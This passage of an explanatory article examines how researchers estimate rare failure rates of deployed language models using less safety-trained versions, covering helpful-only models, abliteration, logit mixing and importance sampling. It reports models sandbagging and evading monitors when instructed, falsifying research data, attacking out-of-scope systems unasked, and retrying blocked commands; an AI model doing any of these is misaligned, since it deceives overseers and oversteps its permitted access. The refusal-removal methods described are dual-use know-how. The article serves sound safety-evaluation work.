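# Using less safety-trained versions of a language model to estimate how often the deployed version fails

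## Rare failures and the less safety-trained versions of a model

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid other unwanted behaviour, such as writing insecure code or telling users what they want to hear. This safety training often makes a behaviour rare without removing it. A tester may send one prompt a thousand times and never see a failure that occurs regularly in a service answering millions of people a day. Most testers cannot generate enough outputs to count such failures directly in the deployed model, which is the released, safety-trained version whose failure rate they want to know. Researchers have therefore begun to study versions of the same model with weaker, removed or reversed safety training, in which the failure is common. Most published experiments use a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, as a stand-in for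 the deployed model.

### The failure rate at one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Token u with logit z(u) gets the probability

P(u) = exp(z(u)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v and T is a setting called the temperature. At temperature 1 the next token comes from the model's own probabilities, unaltered. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. In the limit of zero, known as greedy decoding, the highest-scoring token always wins and the same prompt gives the same output every time. One complete output sampled from the model is a rollout, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

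A judge, which can be a simple program or a second language model, then decides which rollouts count as failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a simple program in its running example. A model has to complete a line of Python that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A dedicated library function does this safely, and the judge is a parser that flags the unsafe alternative, a plain equality test.

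The failure rate p at a prompt x is the probability that one rollout is a failure, or equivalently the total probability of all the outputs that the judge would flag:

p(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all failing outputs y.

So p belongs to a prompt, a temperature and a judge together, and a change in any of them can change it.

### What direct sampling costs

Direct sampling estimates p, the probability that a rollout from the deployed model fails, by drawing n rollouts, counting the failures k, and reporting k/n. On average k equals np, so a tester needs 1/p rollouts to expect one failure. Even with that many, the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% when p is small, because (1 − p)^(1/p) is close to 1/e.

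A single observed failure also gives a poor estimate of p. When p is small, the standard deviation of the count is about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). To bring that down to 10%, the tester needs np = 100, or n = 100/p rollouts. For one prompt, this means a million rollouts if the failure occurs once in 10,000, and a hundred million if it occurs once in a million. The judge has to label every rollout.

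Developers sample at scale when a behaviour is common enough. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the system card for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on the model's responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts and flagged 0.17% of them. Those roughly 170 flagged responses give a relative error of about 8% on the rate over that set of prompts. If the behaviour had been a hundred times rarer, the same number of prompts would have produced only one or two flagged responses.

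Testers often count zero failures, but "zero is not a rate", as Reichherzer and colleagues put it, so testers can only state an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent rollouts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

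Reichherzer and colleagues take an example from a study in which Schoen and colleagues trained models against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. The study reports no misgrading by a trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 evaluation rollouts. If those rollouts are independent draws, the 95% upper limit on the misgrading rate is 3/2,800, or roughly 1 in 900. At that rate, misgrading would still occur about a thousand times in every million comparable rollouts. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, and the count is not enough to distinguish these cases.

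The problem is worse when testing whether some safety training helped. In the secret-token example, Reichherzer and colleagues compare the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with a copy they fine-tuned to write the secure form. Two thousand rollouts from each typically contain no failure. Both models then get the same upper limit on their failure rate, about 1 in 670, so these samples can't establish whether the fine-tuning made the failure rarer. Telling the two rates apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts, for a prompt whose answer is a single expression.

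### The same prompt ten thousand times

Safety evaluations commonly try many prompts and sample one output, or a few, from each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this approach misses. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five safety-trained open-weight models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). For each prompt they generated one greedy output and 10,000 rollouts at temperature 1. A judge model fine-tuned for this benchmark scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted outputs scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

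| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy output | Prompts with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test finds about five prompts with a harmful answer, and repeated sampling finds about 230. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on both measures, the number rises from one to about 56. The models' ranking can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples per prompt, but to more prompts when they drew over 1,000.

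The right-hand column gives the share of prompts for which the judge flagged at least one output in 10,000 attempts, not the failure rate on any one prompt. A prompt with one flagged output may have a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 (or the judge may have made a mistake), while another prompt counted in the same column may produce failures half the time. Llama-3.1-8B produced nothing harmful on roughly 26% of prompts, but by the 3/n rule, its failure rate on each of them could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300.

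The experiment took 3.13 million rollouts per model, but 10,000 rollouts per prompt give a relative error of 10% or less only where the failure rate is 1% or higher. For rarer failures, the experiment shows that they exist and roughly how rare they are.

### How researchers obtain a sibling

Developers often already have a less safety-trained version called a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several "helpful-only" snapshots, which it defines as models with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. A developer can also start from the safety-trained model and train it to stop refusing. At OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.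 They added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates on such prompts fell to near 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

An earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before or during its safety training, requires no extra training to make. For some of their coding tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues pair checkpoints only a few steps apart in a single training run that teaches the secure behaviour. But an earlier checkpoint is not always less safe. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts before one stage of reinforcement learning, but complied in about 1 of 100 afterward.

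Other siblings come from editing a finished model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depends on a single direction in each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Erasing that direction largely stops the model from refusing, and the edited copy is called an abliterated model. Arditi and colleagues reported minimal effect on other abilities, but the effect varies with the tool and the model. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) measured changes on a school mathematics test that ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. A sibling that has lost a quarter of its mathematics score may also fail in different ways from the deployed model.

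Activation steering has a similar effect without changing the weights. Angell and colleagues compute the average difference between a model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model generates text. A larger multiple makes harmful outputs more frequent, but it also makes the steered model less like the one whose failure rate the researchers want to estimate.

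Researchers can also train a model directly toward the failure. Reichherzer and colleagues trained three checkpoints to write secure code and three to write insecure code. After the same number of training steps, the insecure training had shifted the token probabilities more. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which raises skill as well as compliance.

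The last kind of sibling is a mixture of two models' logits, and nobody has to train or store it. At each step a program runs both models on the same text and combines their scores:

z_mixed = z_deployed + a · (z_sibling − z_deployed).

It draws the next token from the result, appends it to the text and repeats. Setting a = 0 gives the deployed model, a = 1 gives the sibling, and values in between give a graded series of models. Values above 1 exaggerate the sibling's differences from the deployed model, which lets a researcher get "reversed" safety training from two checkpoints that both rarely fail. Each token requires two model runs. Goodfire notes that stronger amplification makes the text less coherent.

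### Who can use which sibling

| Sibling | What a researcher needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | A copy without harmlessness training, or the means to train refusals away | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone with the skill and computing power |
| Earlier checkpoint | Saved versions from the training run | The developer; outsiders if the developer publishes them |
| Abliterated model | The weights | The developer; anyone for open-weight models |
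| Activation-steered model | The weights, and access to activations during generation | The same |
| Model fine-tuned toward the failure | The weights, examples or a reward for the failure, and computing power | The same |
| Mixture of logits | Two versions with the same tokenizer, and the full next-token probabilities of both on the same text | The developer; anyone for a pair of open-weight models |

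The developer of a closed commercial model controls nearly everything these methods require. An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies might still make failures more common with a suitable prompt, as Angell and colleagues mention. But to estimate the deployed model's failure rate from those failures, most methods also need the probability that the model gives to each token, which a text reply does not contain. Angell and colleagues list the need for model weights as a limitation of their method, and suggest that future work might need only output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of a reply.

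Even for open-weight models, outside researchers can't always get the less safety-trained versions. Wallace and colleagues published their results but not the weights of their maliciously fine-tuned models, so an outside group that wanted one would have to train its own.

### Finding a failure, measuring a ceiling, estimating a rate

A sibling can serve several purposes, and a number obtained for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

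Some researchers, such as those at Goodfire, only want to find out which failures exist. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on data in which 5% of the medical advice was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt about a marriage. About 1 in 10,000 rollouts was harmful. When they mixed logits to exaggerate what the fine-tuning had changed, the share rose to 1 in 30, so someone reading thirty outputs could notice a problem that ordinary testing would probably have missed. Goodfire states that the method detects behaviours but does not measure their prevalence, which it would overestimate, in this case by a factor of more than 300. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, also amplifies the difference in logits between a fine-tuned model and its base to expose behaviours that the fine-tuning has hidden.

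Developers mostly use less safety-trained versions of a model to measure its capability ceiling, the most it can do. Refusals can hide this ceiling. On one of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. A version without refusals gives a more useful score. Anthropic counts the scores of every snapshot, including the helpful-only ones, when it assesses what a model can do. It calls this a conservative choice, made because different snapshots did better in different areas of risk. But a capability ceiling doesn't measure how often a model behaves dangerously. A model with a high ceiling may show the dangerous behaviour once in ten rollouts or once in ten billion.

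Estimating the deployed model's failure rate is the most demanding use of a sibling, because the sibling's own failure rate does not determine the deployed model's. A sibling that fails in 1 of 30 rollouts is compatible with a deployed model that fails in 1 of 10,000, as in Goodfire's example, or in 1 of a billion. Researchers can estimate the deployed model's rate through importance sampling, which takes the sibling's failures and reweights each by how much less (or more) likely the deployed model was to write it. They can also measure the failure rate in a series of versions between the sibling and the deployed model, then extend the trend to the point where failures are too rare to count. Both methods save rollouts, but each relies on an assumption. Importance sampling requires that the sibling's failures include the forms that failure takes in the deployed model. Extrapolation requires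 that the trend continue where nobody has measured it.

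## What tests of helpful-only models measure

Developers report their tests of helpful-only models in system cards, the safety reports they publish with a new release. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots (checkpoints) with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. Most results in the card come from the released model, but for many of the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot. A published score for biology or hacking may therefore come from a version that customers can't use.

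### Checking low scores for refusals and sandbagging

A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Anthropic looked for refusals and sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from these tests. The sample included transcripts from two partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, from the final model, and from a helpful-only version. If a test had a helpful-only run, all the sampled transcripts for that test came from that run.

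Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave each transcript a sandbagging score, which covered refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, and signs that the tested model had considered any of these. It also gave a concern score for anything unusual or worrying. A researcher checked the grader's responses wherever the sandbagging score was above zero or the concern score was at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader missed no cases, finding zero in 1,000 transcripts means the 95% upper limit on the rate of explicit sandbagging in such transcripts is about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule.

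Sandbagging might also not be visible in a transcript, but if the tendency developed partway through training, scores on some tasks should fall from one snapshot to a later one. Anthropic had at least five trials on two or more snapshots for around 200 tasks, and on eight of them an earlier snapshot clearly outscored a later one. Five of the eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On three of these five, later safety-trained snapshots often refused, while the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly. The other two weapons tasks had very few refusals, and Anthropic had no clear explanation for the drops, though a cursory investigation pointed to benign causes. Two more of the eight were AI research tasks that were close to their maximum score and easy to game. Anthropic attributed the drop on the last task, in cybersecurity, to a quirk of the model's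 behaviour in short contexts.

### An influence campaign that the released model refuses

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model could run a covert political campaign on social media by itself. The model worked in a simulation of several platforms, with tools to obtain accounts, publish posts and track their reach over a campaign of several weeks. The platforms banned accounts and limited posting, so the model had to adapt. Its assigned goal was to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other.

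Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, using a helpful-only version. The released version refused to take part. At the hardest level, the helpful-only version's median score was 23.5 out of 32 for the first scenario and 26 for the second. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower, at 21 and 24. Anthropic judged that the newer model's performance was still well below what an autonomous campaign would need, and that a person would have to direct many of the steps.

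A score of 26 out of 32 measures how well the model carried out the work. It doesn't mean the model has an 81% chance of running a successful campaign, and Anthropic does not say what score an autonomous campaign would need. The score is also the median of eight runs, so it describes a typical run. The best run would be a closer measure of what the model can do.

### Refusals in the GPT-6 Astra tests

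OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. One set of biology tests concerns help that a novice might need to make a known biological weapon. Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI also reported a score that counted each refusal as correct. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63.3% to 90%, a difference of 16 questions.

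SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses another method and leaves refused questions out. Applied to the same 60 questions, the three methods give different results:

| Treatment of the 16 refused questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Count them as right | 54 of 60 | 90% |

The expert baseline for this test is 80%, so Astra falls below or above it depending on how the tester treats refusals. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice, but it can make a model seem more capable when it has only become more likely to refuse. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to this effect.

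OpenAI added a helpful-only version for several harder biology tests, which serve as proxies for the ability to design novel threats. It does not state which version it used for the cybersecurity tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures progress in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With default access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under a programme for vetted security professionals. A model behind the default safeguards would probably not have scored 100% on ExploitBench, so OpenAI probably removed or relaxed some safeguard for that test. The card does not show whether it changed the model's training or the filters around it.

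### The ceiling argument

Developers use these scores to argue about the most that a deployed model could do. The argument has four premises:

1. Refusals hide some of what the deployed model can do.
2. Removing the refusals costs the model none of its abilities.
3. The test brings out the abilities that the helpful-only model has.
4. Later training adds no further ability.

If all four hold, the deployed model can't do better than the helpful-only one, so a low helpful-only score means that the deployed model isn't capable of causing the harm.

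There is good evidence that refusals hide ability, from gpt-oss's score of 0.0 to the three weapons-related tasks that later snapshots of Opus 4.6 often refused. But refusals don't hide much on every test. OpenAI gives scores for both versions of Astra on four of the harder biology tests:

| Test | Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how mutations change a human protein, SHP2 (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
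| Predict which coronaviruses enter which cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Pick the protein that binds to a target (higher is better) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests, worse on a third, SHP2, and equally badly on the fourth. The lower SHP2 score may be due to chance, or the extra training may have reduced the model's ability. Evidence from other models is mixed. Removing refusals did not lower gpt-oss's benchmark scores, but it did lower those of some of Young's abliterated models.

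Developers can guard against such a loss by reporting the higher of the two versions' scores, as OpenAI did for the SHP2 test. This works only if the standard version attempts the test. If it refuses, as Opus 5 did with the influence campaigns, there is no second score to compare, and a loss of ability in the helpful-only version could go unnoticed.

It is hard to show that a test brings out everything a model can do. Anthropic tried to measure how well Opus 4.6 could take a harmful action so rarely that pre-release testing would miss it. It had little confidence in the results and found the model "clearly under-elicited", meaning the test had not drawn out its full ability.

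In another test, SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitored it. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of runs when the monitor could see its reasoning, and in 46% when it could plan out of the monitor's view. Some of the increase must come from the monitor having less information. Still, a tester who had run only the first version would have estimated the model's maximum success rate at less than half of the second figure.

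OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, further fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might produce higher ones. A tester can't treat such a score as an upper limit without some reason to think it is close to the model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues tried to bring the two closer by giving gpt-oss extra training in biology and cybersecurity.

Removing refusals also does not prevent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes an experiment in which OpenAI told the model to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all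 of it. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can often sandbag without being caught, but not how often it would do so on its own. For a model that can do this, a transcript review like the one for Opus 4.6 would be weak evidence that its low scores reflect its real ability.

Tests can overstate ability too. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore suspects that the score of 100% is inflated. On flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its highest success rate was 31.5%. An inflated score may still be a valid upper limit on ability, but a failure rate calculated from it will be too high.

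Later training can add abilities that an earlier helpful-only model lacks. OpenAI found that Astra became better at controlling the content of its written reasoning over the course of reinforcement learning, so a helpful-only version made from an early checkpoint would have missed some of that gain. Testing snapshots throughout training, including the release candidate, reduces this problem. It can't account for what a developer adds after release. Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI released "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model and have their own cloud computer and browser. (Later training can also introduce failures that no earlier version had, which is a separate problem from added ability.)

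The ceiling argument is most convincing when a helpful-only model fails by a wide margin in a test that gave it every advantage. If the model succeeds, the argument gives no reassurance. OpenAI places Astra at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. For such a model, the risk depends on how often it tries to do harm and how often something stops it.

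### Why a ceiling is not a rate

Even in tests of ability, a model's best result can be far from its usual result. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra ten long hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once, but that its average success rate was 59%. That average measures how often Astra succeeds when it is given a hacking task and complies. A deployed model's failure rate also depends on how often it complies.

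For a harmful task that requires skill, the failure rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(failure) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

The deployed model's failure rate can be estimated as the probability that it tries to do a harmful task instead of refusing, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds once it tries. This formula assumes that a failure requires an attempt, so it doesn't suit every kind of failure. For example, a model can write insecure code without trying to do anything wrong.

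A helpful-only model attempts nearly every task, so its score estimates only P(success | attempt), the probability that the model succeeds at a task it attempts. Its attempt rate gives no information about the deployed model's, because the developer trained the two models to differ in this rate.

Suppose that a helpful-only model succeeds at a harmful task in 30% of its attempts, and that the deployed model attempts such a task once in every 10,000 requests. The estimated failure rate is

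1/10,000 × 0.30 = 3/100,000.

The calculation is right only if the requests the deployed model attempts are as hard as those in the test. Suppose half of the test's tasks are easy, with a 55% success rate, and half are hard, with a 5% success rate, so the average is 30%. Suppose also that the deployed model attempts 1.9 in 10,000 easy requests and 0.1 in 10,000 hard ones. If it receives equal numbers of each, its overall attempt rate is 1 in 10,000 and its failure rate is about 5 in 100,000. If the two attempt rates are swapped, the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, even though the average success rate and the overall attempt rate are the same in both cases.

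Real refusals are uneven in this way. According to OpenAI, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score by 27 percentage points on the laboratory-knowledge test but by only 4 on a test of correcting published laboratory protocols. A request may get past a model's refusals because it looks harmless, and such a request might be easier or harder to fulfil than an openly dangerous one. The deployed model may also make a weaker attempt than the helpful-only model, for example by leaving out the dangerous details, which would lower its success rate even on identical requests.

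The formula may also save only a modest amount of sampling. Measuring a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 3.3 million rollouts. Measuring an attempt rate of 1 in 10,000 to the same precision takes a million, so using the helpful-only score reduces the number by a factor of about three, but adds the score's own error to the result. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the reduction would be a thousandfold. A helpful-only model therefore helps most when attempts rarely succeed. Successful safety training makes the attempts themselves rare, which is the case where a helpful-only model helps least.

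Testers can also sometimes save time on long tasks. Astra took 29 hours to develop its first working attack on a browser in one of OpenAI's tests. A tester who only wants to know whether the model will attempt such a task can often stop after the first few steps.

### Measuring attempts

A tester has to measure the attempt rate on the deployed model itself, and that rate varies with the request. In Anthropic's tests, which left out the additional safeguards that may apply in deployment, Opus 5 refused openly malicious coding requests 89% of the time and malicious tasks that involved operating a computer 94% of the time. It also refused the influence campaigns. None of these tests resembles ordinary use, in which most people ask for nothing harmful.

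Testers can look for harm that nobody requests by sampling the model's behaviour on ordinary work. Anthropic reran 9,000 of its own programmers' past requests with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. By the 3/n rule, sabotage that Anthropic's check could recognise would occur in fewer than about 1 in 3,000 such requests.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did enough runs to measure a low rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that a near-final version of Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research project. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm the false data would do, which puts the upper limit on the rate with that prompt at about 1 in 6,700. Apollo doesn't treat these low rates as strong evidence about Astra's behaviour elsewhere, partly because the model often showed in its reasoning that it knew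 it was in a test.

Measuring the success rate, however, doesn't always require a helpful-only model. In SHADE-Arena, Anthropic instructs the released model to carry out the harmful side task. OpenAI wanted to know whether monitors would notice Astra attacking a server that it was supposed to leave alone. Astra hardly ever did this by itself, so OpenAI told it to. If the deployed model will follow such an instruction, its success rate can be measured directly, though it may not act with the same skill when nobody has told it to.

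### Weaker training and disabled classifiers

Refusal training is one way to stop harmful outputs. OpenAI also uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations with Astra. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those and blocks replies it classifies as too dangerous. Developers sometimes turn classifiers off for a test, which is different from testing a helpful-only model.

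With the classifiers off, the model itself is the same. It gives every reply the same probability as before, and the only change is that more of its harmful replies reach the user. A helpful-only model has different training and therefore different probabilities. For a single reply, a third factor describes the classifiers' contribution:

P(harm reaches the user) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(no block | success).

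Testing the deployed model without its classifiers measures the product of the first two factors without assuming anything about how another model fails. Testing a helpful-only model measures only the second factor. In the example, if the deployed model produces a harmful reply in 3 of 100,000 cases and the classifiers miss one in ten of those replies, a harmful reply reaches the user in 3 of every million cases.

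A tester can also use a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off. For its capability tests, SecureBio had a standard and a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra, both with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off. SecureBio then tested refusals on a safeguarded configuration, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. A result from one of these configurations can't replace a result from another.

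Multiplying by the classifiers' miss rate is less reliable for an agent, a model that takes many actions in a row, because blocking one action changes the rest of the run. In one of OpenAI's coding tools, a second model can block a command and send the agent the reason, and the agent then continues. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a block in 5% of rollouts, mostly by trying a similar command, and Astra never did. These second attempts would not occur in a run without the safeguard.

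The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied harmful actions that a pre-release version of Astra took without being asked. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. It sometimes attacked open-source projects that were not part of the task, but did so much less often when its instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI did not say in its account of the test whether its classifiers were running, but The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the cyber classifiers were off.

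This test used Astra with its own safety training, so the result combines how often the model attempts an attack with how often it succeeds. A helpful-only version would be a poor substitute here because nobody asked for the attack, so there was no harmful request to refuse. The result also does not account for anything the classifiers would have stopped. Other language models simulated all the tools, and Astra's reasoning frequently mentioned that the environment might not be real. The Institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

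## Reweighting failures sampled from the less safe model

Importance sampling reweights failures sampled from a less safety-trained version to estimate how often the deployed model fails. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have long used this method to estimate the probability of rare events. Wu and Hilton applied it to small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), but they sampled unusual inputs, whereas estimating a failure rate at one prompt requires sampling unusual outputs.

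### Deriving the estimate

Write P(y) for the probability that the deployed model gives output y at some prompt, Q(y) for the sibling's probability, and h(y) for the judge's label, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The deployed model's failure rate is

p = Σ P(y) h(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y).

This is now an average over outputs drawn from the sibling. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the weight of output y. A researcher can therefore draw n rollouts from the sibling and compute

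estimate = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ).

Rollouts that the judge labels as safe add nothing to the sum.

The researcher needs the probability that each model assigns to every failure in the sample. Sampling from the less safe model already gives its probabilities. To get the deployed model's probability for a failure, the researcher runs the finished text through that model and multiplies the probabilities it assigns to each token. This is faster than generating the text.

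The sibling must also give some probability to every failure that the deployed model can produce. If Q(y) is zero for one of them, that failure never appears in the sample, and the estimate of p leaves out its probability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the requirement is technically met unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. But a failure that the sibling produces once in a trillion rollouts will almost certainly be missing from any sample of practical size.

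If both requirements hold, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average. This is true for any sibling, however often it fails, because the expected contribution of each rollout is Σ Q(y) w(y) h(y) = p.

Suppose only one output counts as a failure at some prompt. The sibling writes it with probability 0.4 and the deployed model with probability 0.00002, so its weight is 0.00002/0.4 = 0.00005. In 1,000 rollouts the sibling fails about 400 times, and the estimate is 400 × 0.00005/1,000 = 0.00002. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 15, so the relative error is about 4%. With 1,000 rollouts from the deployed model, a researcher would see no failure about 98% of the time, and would need about 33 million rollouts to match the 4% error.

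### Why the variance matters

A researcher usually computes the estimate once, so it isn't enough for it to be right on average. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its variance into two parts. In relative terms,

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the sibling's failure rate and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. The term (1 − r)/r shrinks as the sibling fails more often. D measures how uneven the weights are, and is zero when every failure has the same weight, as in the example with one failing output.

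Now suppose there are two failing outputs, each with probability 0.00001 in the deployed model. The sibling produces output A with probability 0.39 and output B with probability 0.01. The two models' overall failure rates are the same as before, but the weights are about 0.000026 for A and 0.001 for B. In 1,000 rollouts, about ten copies of B contribute half of the estimate, and the relative error rises from 4% to 16%.

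The effective sample size describes this loss. It is the number of equally weighted failures that would give an equally precise average weight:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example with outputs A and B, 400 failures have an effective sample size of about 39. The formula uses only the failures in the sample, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that the sibling rarely produces.

The ideal sibling would write nothing but failures, in the same proportions as the deployed model's own failures. Every weight would then equal p, and a single rollout would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this sibling without already knowing p, but researchers can measure how far a real one is from it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly

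exp(KL),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For rare failures, it is the average of log(F(y)/Q(y)) over the deployed model's failures, where F is the distribution of the ideal sibling. In direct sampling, Q is the deployed model itself, F(y)/Q(y) is always 1/p, and the rule gives 1/p rollouts. For the sibling that writes the only failing output with probability 0.4, it gives 2.5. These numbers are thresholds for getting any useful estimate, and a precise one takes many more.

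Chatterjee and Diaconis describe the threshold as a kind of cut-off. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives their error bounds for sample sizes above and below it. If the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average, a sample much smaller than the threshold will probably give an estimate that is too low. In a safety test, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because it makes the deployed model look safer than it is.

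### Why long outputs are harder

Like an output's probability, its weight is a product over tokens, with one ratio for each:

w(y) = Π P(yₜ | earlier text) / Q(yₜ | earlier text).

Small differences in token probabilities can multiply into very large weights. If every token of a 300-token reply is 5% more likely under the deployed model than under the sibling, the reply's weight is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about two million. Large weights are a problem only because they vary between failures. This reply would count as much as two million replies that are equally likely under both models.

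Random differences between tokens' ratios partly cancel, but they still make the weights very uneven. Suppose a sibling fails every time, and each token's ratio varies by about 20% in either direction, independently of the others. Over 300 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √300, or about 3.5. Half of the failures then have weights below 1/400 of the average, and only about 4% have weights above the average. The Chatterjee and Diaconis threshold is about 400 rollouts, even though every rollout is a failure. For replies ten times as long, it is about 10²⁶ rollouts.

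The weight includes a ratio for each generated token but none for the prompt, because both models receive the same prompt. Reasoning models and agents can generate thousands of tokens before they fail, so the weight can include thousands of ratios. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, where the weight includes the ratios for all the reasoning and all the model's replies, but they tested only single replies from non-reasoning models.

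Other methods avoid these weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling only from the original model and using more of the budget on partial outputs that seem likely to lead to failures. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe version but extrapolate a trend in failure rates instead of reweighting individual outputs.

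### Steering, mixing and switching

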